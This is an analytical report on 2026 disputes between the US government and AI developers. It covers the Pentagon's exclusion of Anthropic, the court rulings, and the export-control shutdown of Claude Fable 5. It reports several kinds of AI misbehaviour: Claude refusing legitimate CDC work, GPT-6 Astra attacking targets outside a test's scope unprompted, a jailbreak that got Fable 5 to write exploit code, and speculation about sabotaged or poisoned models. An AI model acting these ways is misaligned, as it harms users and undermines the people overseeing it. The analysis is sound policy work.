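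### The cost of depending on one supplier

Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems in February 2026, according to an Axios report cited in Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. He argued that any single supplier might fall behind because the leading model changes so often.

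An example with invented figures shows how dependence gives a supplier power. Suppose that a model is worth 100 a year to an agency after it has paid the usual price, while the best substitute is worth 80. Switching costs 50 once, for retraining, security reviews and new software. Over three years, leaving would cost the agency:

3 × (100 − 80) + 50 = 110

The supplier can therefore raise its price by up to 110 over three years, or almost 37 a year, before the agency would be better off leaving. The same limit applies to non-monetary demands, such as a usage policy that rules out some of the agency's work. The agency should stay if that work is worth 30 a year to it, a loss of 90 over three years, but should leave if the work is worth 40 a year, a loss of 120.

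When the agency first chose a model, the supplier's advantage was only 60, because the agency would have had to set up whichever model it chose. It grew by 50 once staff and software had adapted to the supplier's product. This is why a developer might be willing to sell its model for $1 at the start.

Now suppose the agency keeps a second model running alongside the first. Staff already know it and it has passed its security review, so switching costs only 10 and the total cost of leaving is 3 × 20 + 10 = 70. If competition also improves the second model until it is worth 90 a year, the total falls to 3 × 10 + 10 = 40. Keeping the second model might cost 5 a year, or 15 over three years, which is a low price for making it easier to leave. But a second supplier doesn't help if it insists on the same limits as the first.

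The agency could instead hold a copy of the model weights, with a legal right to keep running them if the supplier left. It would lose updates but keep the service. Suppose the ageing copy is worth 95 in the first year, 85 in the second and 75 in the third, after running costs. The total is 255 instead of 300, so the agency would lose 45 if the supplier left. In a longer dispute, the copy would fall further behind. A developer would also probably charge a lot for this right, because spies could steal the extra copy.

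The Pentagon was slow to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered a six-month phase-out on 27 February 2026, one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the Maven part had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, more than seven months after the order, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using the products. By then an appeals court had let the exclusion stand (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

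The BBC's unnamed sources said that the military was still using Claude the week before that statement, including in operations against Iran. Michael's account and theirs can both be true if Claude had been removed from Maven but was still used in other systems. A source close to Palantir had told Scientific American in March that swapping the models themselves was simple. Most of the delay probably came from other things, such as approvals, customised software and people's habits.

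The government chose to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic never cut the Pentagon off, and Amodei had promised to help with a smooth transition. We can therefore learn a lot from the episode about how hard it is to switch developers, but little about what would happen if a developer suddenly withdrew its model during a war.

The Pentagon has since spread its risk across more suppliers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection to bring AI to its secret and more highly classified networks, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026). SpaceX had taken over xAI by then. The Pentagon has fewer than eight independent alternatives, because some of these companies mainly supply cloud computing or chips. Reflection is a start-up that aims to publish its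 model weights, which could give the government something closer to its own copy of a model.

### Does AI improve government work?

Most of the evidence about GenAI.mil comes from the Pentagon. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August, the Pentagon was still reporting more than 1.7 million (MeriTalk, *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*). That figure is over half of the intended users, but it may include people who logged in only once. Some users also had little choice, since the Navy told its commands to move to the platform by 30 April.

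The Pentagon's best example is an operations order, the detailed plan for a military exercise, that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps wrote with GenAI.mil. The department told Congress that nine writers finished it in six weeks, and that a much larger staff would traditionally take six to nine months. But this is one case that the department picked itself, with no comparison group and no published assessment of the plan's quality.

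Users have mixed views. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another said that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil cannot work inside an email inbox or connect to other software. The same official complained of being unable to build agents on the platform, although Stanley had said that it supported more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The official and Stanley may have meant different things by "agent", which can refer to a chatbot with saved instructions or to a much more complex program that acts on its own.

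British evaluations give better evidence about office work. In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which uses OpenAI's models. The civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own trial of 1,000 licences and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. In a small set of observed tasks, Copilot users wrote summaries faster but did worse at analysing spreadsheet data.

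Those trials used older models, so newer ones may do better. The trials also tested drafting and summarising, which are easier to measure than intelligence work. For Maven, the public evidence is Michael's statement that users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and he did not say whether any of the three models had made targeting more accurate.

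## Who decides what a government may use a model for?

Anthropic wanted its usage policy to limit what the US military could do with Claude. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a lawful-use clause that would remove those limits. They disagreed about only two uses, but the dispute led to a presidential ban on Anthropic's products and to two lawsuits, which have had opposite results so far.

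### The two exclusions

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed the emails and internal memos. Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive hacking and collect some kinds of intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. Both prohibitions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical way to check or enforce them.

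The Pentagon accepted these terms for a long time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In September 2025, the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. During those talks, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept these two.

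Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails about the terms from December to March. Amodei wanted to exclude autonomous killing because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for it and a mistake could be disastrous. He also wanted to exclude surveillance, where he worried that the law had not kept up with AI. For example, US agencies can already buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. Human analysts could never go through all those records, but a model could turn them into profiles of millions of people.

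On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. After that, Michael could not accept Anthropic's terms without making an exception to his department's policy.

### The threats and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Lin's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

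On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law gave him the power to order this.

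Hegseth's order about other companies was the real source of pressure. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, and in February 2026 the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year:

$200 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 1.4%

The contract also ran for two years, so it came to at most about 0.7% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which the company could easily have given up. Losing every customer and supplier with a defence contract would have been harder. Amazon and Google, for example, both work for the Pentagon and provide compute for Claude, so Hegseth's order, read literally, could have cut Anthropic off from that compute.

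More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the ban. The company estimated that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the value of the Pentagon contract. Anthropic made these estimates for its own lawsuit, and they remain largely untested because a court blocked most of the measures within a month.

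Michael wrote the only analysis behind the designation, a four-page memo, on Monday 2 March, after the announcement. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

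### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The agreement lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The Pentagon probably accepted these limits because of their wording, even though they look at least as strict as Anthropic's. The contract language that OpenAI published at the time allowed all lawful purposes. It barred OpenAI's models from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy already required human control. A Pentagon directive dating from 2012 requires human judgement over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Such a change could narrow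 OpenAI's limit but would not have affected Anthropic's.

OpenAI also said it would rely on technical safeguards, or a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, and Anthropic could not check whether its own exclusions were followed. A safeguard that OpenAI really controls could protect people better than a stricter rule that nobody enforces, but outsiders cannot tell how well it works on a classified network.

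### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so on 9 March the company went to two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Annual defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
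| Where Anthropic sued | District court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Interim decision | 26 March: court blocked the designation | 8 April: court refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Present effect | Permanently blocked | In force for Pentagon contracts |

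At the interim stage, the courts were answering different questions. Lin had to consider Trump's and Hegseth's public orders as well as the section 3252 designation. She found that the measures were probably unlawful and were doing Anthropic serious harm. She wrote that if the Pentagon was really worried about security, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to do that and to switch to another developer, so it placed little burden on the government.

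The appeals judges had only the section 4713 exclusion before them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war. They did not decide who was right. In their order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they set a hearing for 19 May and asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Lin's injunction may have made it easier for them to refuse Anthropic's request, because it had already blocked the measures that threatened the company's business outside defence.

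### The August and September rulings

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

The government's explanation changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence,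 but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude so that it would not perform authorised military work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought that the 2018 law made them irrelevant. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to it after delivery. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that the law also required a hostile motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies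 Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority's reasoning is technically sounder than Michael's memo, because refusals learned in training remain after delivery. But it applies to every developer, since OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models to refuse some requests. If control over training is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon can exclude whichever supplier it chooses.

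Both courts considered a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the commercial version rather than the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin found no sign of malice. The appeals court took the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail to cooperate at a dangerous moment. Both readings are reasonable, because the California case depended on Anthropic's intentions and the Washington case on what Claude might do.

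The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit thought the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. Hegseth signed both measures on the same day after the same four-page memo, so it is hard to believe he had entirely different motives for them.

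Contractors don't have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq, and other federal agencies may still buy it. The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, although the NSA had reportedly used Mythos during the dispute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a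 small basis for a forecast (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the petition was public by early December.

Michael has not softened his position. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court record shows only two exclusions in the military policy, and neither matches his description. He may have meant the stricter commercial policy, which could apply to a weapons manufacturer that buys Claude for its own use.

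Anthropic had gone public the day before at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The exclusion that survived has clearly not crippled the company, but that is weak evidence about the effect of the broader measures, which were in force for only four weeks.

### The Pentagon's argument

Hegseth's and Michael's statements amount to roughly this argument:

1. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide how the armed forces act. Nobody elected Anthropic.
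2. The law already limits what the military may do. A company that adds its own limits puts its judgement in place of the elected government's.
3. Soldiers need tools that work when they are ordered to act, because a refusal could cost lives.
4. Nobody can inspect a model well enough to rule out hidden restrictions, so the military has to trust the developer.
5. The Pentagon should therefore buy only from developers that accept every lawful use, and should keep the others out of its supply chain.

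Points 1 and 2 are a good reason to buy from another company, but they don't justify punishing the one that declined, and Trump's order went much further than a change of supplier. Point 2 also depends on the law being clear. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first whether an operation is lawful, and if the operation is secret, a court may never hear about it.

Point 3 is correct, but a developer can agree by contract to all lawful uses and still deliver a model that refuses some of them by mistake. Point 4 applies to every developer, as the government conceded, so the Pentagon needs some other reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. The reason it offered was largely the company's public behaviour.

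The supply-chain concern has more merit than Lin acknowledged. If a contractor builds Claude into a targeting system, the Pentagon may depend on Anthropic without having chosen to. Keeping Claude out of that system is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't require the contractor to stop using Claude for payroll.

### Anthropic's argument

Amodei's emails and public statements support a different conclusion:

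1. Anthropic knows how its models fail, and Claude is not reliable enough to kill people without human control.
2. The law has gaps. It permits kinds of surveillance that were harmless only because they used to be impractical.
3. A company is free to turn down business and to explain why in public.
4. Anthropic may therefore sell Claude with two exclusions. The Pentagon may go elsewhere if it dislikes them, but may not punish the company.

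The argument that models are too unreliable for some uses is strong for now. Manufacturers routinely say what their products are unfit for, and a buyer would be foolish to ignore them. But the Pentagon tests each version of Claude in realistic scenarios and knows more about military operations than Anthropic does. The argument would also no longer apply if models became reliable enough. A company that would refuse to sell even a perfectly reliable autonomous weapon has a moral objection and should defend it as one.

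The argument about gaps in the law shows that somebody should write new rules for surveillance, but not that Anthropic should. The company can answer that it was not making rules for anyone else, since officials remained free to use another developer's model. That answer was less convincing than usual in February 2026, because Claude was the only model on the military's classified networks. Excluding a use in Anthropic's contract was almost the same as banning it until the Pentagon brought in a replacement.

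Anthropic's strongest argument is that a developer should be free to refuse. After Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018, the Pentagon still signed new AI contracts with it. Lin also protected the freedom to explain a refusal, which matters because developers are among the few people who know what their models do badly. If criticism can cost a developer billions of dollars, others will keep quiet about similar problems, as thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned the court.

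### A lawful use that nobody foresaw

Suppose the Pentagon learns of a foreign spy ring inside the United States. Officials want to use a model to search a million Americans' location records, bought from a data broker, for people who have met a known spy. Their lawyers say this is legal. The search might count as mass surveillance under Anthropic's contract, though neither side had such a search in mind when they signed it.

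The Pentagon's argument is strong here if the spies are about to act, because no contract can list every case in advance and officials can't wait for a company's lawyers to meet. But Congress may not have foreseen the search either, so "lawful" may mean only that nobody has banned it yet.

A contract could let officials go ahead for a few days if they immediately informed an independent inspector or a congressional committee. The company would then have no veto, and the agency would not be the only judge of its own conduct.

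### A refusal during an operation

In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in military decisions. He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy. Anthropic presumably saw the phone call as a way to relax a ban, but it would feel like a veto to a commander with ten minutes to decide.

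Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The executive had made a comment to a software supplier, and he did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

The model could also refuse a request in the middle of an operation. For example, it might decline to translate an intercepted threat because the text is violent. Such a refusal would be a malfunction that could get people killed, and Anthropic's argument doesn't justify it. But a lawful-use clause wouldn't prevent it. The Pentagon would need to test the model on violent material beforehand and keep a second model ready.

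### A supplier with political motives

A developer could refuse to work for one president and then drop its objections when a friendlier one took office. Trump more or less accused Anthropic of this when he called it a "radical left, woke company". Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump.

The timing counts against Trump's version. The two exclusions are unlikely to have been invented to obstruct him, because they had already been in place for two years by February 2026. They began under Joe Biden, before Trump won the 2024 election.

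A supplier that openly refuses for political reasons is a nuisance, but the government can replace it. A supplier that secretly sabotaged its model would be far worse, because officials might rely for months on a model it had rigged to give them poor advice. The Pentagon's argument is strongest against that kind of supplier, and Congress wrote section 3252 to deal with it. But the Pentagon produced no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with Claude or planned to.

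Officials can have political motives too. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no. A president with that power could fill the supply chain with developers who never criticise him, and they might be less willing to tell him that a model is unsafe.

### Contracts, technical refusals or legislation?

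| | Who sets the limits | Whom they bind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The developer and the agency | One agency and its contractors | The developer can't see violations on a classified network |
| Refusals built into the model | The developer | Everyone who uses that version | The model may refuse legitimate work, or users may trick it |
| Legislation | Congress | Every agency and developer | Congress is slow, and someone must check secret programmes |

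Contracts can be precise and don't need a vote in Congress. The parties can agree on permitted uses, testing, notice periods and what happens if the relationship ends. But the terms depend on how much each side needs the other, and a new secretary can demand different ones, as Hegseth did in January. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) calls the Pentagon's strategy conflicted and reports that the department had published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems only five months before the dispute. A contract with one company also doesn't cover a rival's model. If Anthropic keeps Claude out of autonomous weapons and another developer doesn't restrict its model, the weapons may get built anyway, possibly with a worse model.

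Technical refusals work even when nobody from the company is watching. They suit acts that are almost never legitimate, such as helping to make a biological weapon. They suit surveillance much less, because the list of names a model receives usually doesn't show whether a judge has signed a warrant. Hidden refusals would also confirm the Pentagon's worst suspicions, so a developer that builds refusals into a military model should describe them to the customer and let the customer test them.

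Legislation best addresses both sides' complaints. Congress is elected, which answers Hegseth's objection to companies setting limits, and it can close the legal gaps that worried Amodei. A law would also apply to all developers, so none would lose a contract by insisting on its limits. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and that the role of companies is "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

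A lawful-use clause makes such laws more powerful, because anything Congress forbids is automatically outside the contract. If Congress required a warrant before agencies could search purchased location data, the contract would no longer allow searches without one, and nobody would have to renegotiate it. But the clause gives very little protection while Congress does nothing. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reporting might tell officials when a model fails, but it wouldn't determine what the military may use the model for.

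## Can a government stop or delay the release of a model?

No federal law requires an American developer to get permission before releasing a model, and President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on early access expressly ruled out compulsory licences. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. The US government can therefore stop a release in practice, at least for a while, although it may have lacked the legal power to do so in this case.

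### The Fable 5 restriction

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which could help with advanced hacking, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, but smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. The US government and UK AISI helped test these safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

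On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

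The people involved have said fairly little on the record about what led to the letter. David Sacks, the former AI czar, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), so his account is partly second-hand. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

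The more dramatic details come from anonymous sources, who told reporters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called senior officials on the Thursday and that at least five other companies had also called. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Another source claimed that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

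### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If this is right, the shutdown denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

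Anthropic was testing its own product, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks, so it is unclear whose evaluation justified the order, unless CAISI reached its view only afterwards.

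Anthropic's tests show that the flaws Amazon found were ordinary, but they don't rule out that somebody could have extended the trick to something worse, and officials could hardly have ruled that out in a day. That uncertainty would justify a pause of a few days while experts checked, but it is a much weaker justification for a pause of 18 days.

### The terms of return

On 26 June the Commerce Department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls completely. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, Anthropic says, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

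According to *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these two models and "future models". He reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Frenkel and Swanson, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*). Anthropic also promised government testers early access, help from its staff, and compute.

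The government thus obtained commitments that Trump's order of 2 June had left voluntary. Kessler told Congress that other developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order.

### Amazon as informant

GeekWire reports that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to put in up to $20 billion more. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with compute, sells Claude to its own cloud customers and develops competing models. It therefore had a reason to keep quiet as an investor and to speak up as a competitor. One of Politico's sources said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, Amazon may not have started the affair.

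Cloud companies can be very useful informants because they have skilled engineers and early access to models. But government testers should reproduce a finding before officials act on it, particularly when the company reporting it has many interests in the outcome.

A government can also act through cloud companies. Developers run most of their models in other companies' data centres, so a government could order a cloud company to cut off a model that its developer refused to withdraw. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those that train powerful models.

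### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never issued one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

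He cited two legal provisions, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second provision seems a poor fit for a ban that also applied to British hospitals, although the Commerce Department could argue that a spy might get access through a customer in an allied country.

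Both provisions apply only if something is exported, and it isn't clear that anything was. Sending model weights abroad would be an export, and showing them to a foreign employee in the United States probably counts as one too. But when an ordinary user asks a question and gets an answer, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that a technology is not "released" to foreigners merely because they could access it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

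The department could reply that foreign developers could copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a process called distillation. It could also reply that the answers themselves might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers this second argument. It would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on every answer would need evidence that Anthropic's safeguards did not work.

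The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Whether such an order is legal will probably remain unsettled until the government issues another one.

### Releases that developers limited themselves

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April without an order from any official, and the meetings with Bessent and the White House came after the announcement. Tom's Hardware reported that outsiders still got into the model that month using information from a data breach.

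In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety rules. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. UK AISI tested Astra before its release with the classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside the test's scope without being asked to. UK AISI had no power to delay the release, and it published this finding more than three weeks after the release began.

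OpenAI made its own decision about Astra, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic. In June the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI complied but objected to making such a process permanent. A developer that expects an order may restrict its model before officials ask, so it is hard to tell how voluntary OpenAI's decision about Astra was.

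### Other powers to delay a release

| Power | Who decides | On what evidence | How a developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Its own judgement of the risk, which it can keep secret | Appeal within the department; limited court review |
| US emergency powers | The President, usually acting through the Treasury | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Apply for a licence or sue |
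| Defense Production Act | The President or an agency acting for him | A finding about national defence needs | Ask the agency for an exception or sue |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the act, or an evaluation showing serious risk | Reply before the decision, then go to the EU courts |
| China's registration rules | Cyberspace Administration of China | The developer's safety assessment and officials' own checks | Administrative review or a lawsuit, at least on paper |

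An appeal against an American export control normally goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau, currently Kessler. Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, though a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and the Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services for Russia. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from the act, and a model's answers might count as such. The Defense Production Act is even less suited to stopping a release, because it mainly makes companies supply things. If the government made a developer fill its orders first, the developer might have too little compute left for a public launch, but the delay would only be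 a side effect.

The European Commission has the clearest power to stop a release. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine one that refuses. It may first negotiate binding commitments. Except in an emergency, the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. A court challenge does not automatically suspend the decision. The power covers only the European market, so the Commission could not have withdrawn Fable 5 from American users.

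In China, a developer must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Guidelines from 2024 called for developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, plus 500 that the model should refuse. These rules can delay a launch, but they mainly concern political and illegal content and do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

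### Licensing or improvisation?

The big advantage of improvised intervention is speed. Fable 5 went offline about a day after Amazon's reported call. A licensing office might take months to approve a model, and it could easily have approved Fable 5, since government testers had already examined the safeguards. So a licensing law would also need an emergency power. In aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft before airlines can use them and can ground them immediately if it discovers a danger.

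Licensing would be much more predictable. An unnamed official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but developers can't plan around a level that nobody has publicly defined. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. The government shouldn't let developers write the standard alone, but with a published scale, they would at least know when to withdraw a model.

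The risk of political misuse is serious under either system. Hegseth, who was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection with that dispute, and the White House's request to OpenAI suggests officials were worried about more than one company. The security concern was probably real. But Lutnick gave no reasons, and Kessler said the order had not gone through the interagency review used for licences, so an order meant as retaliation could have looked the same.

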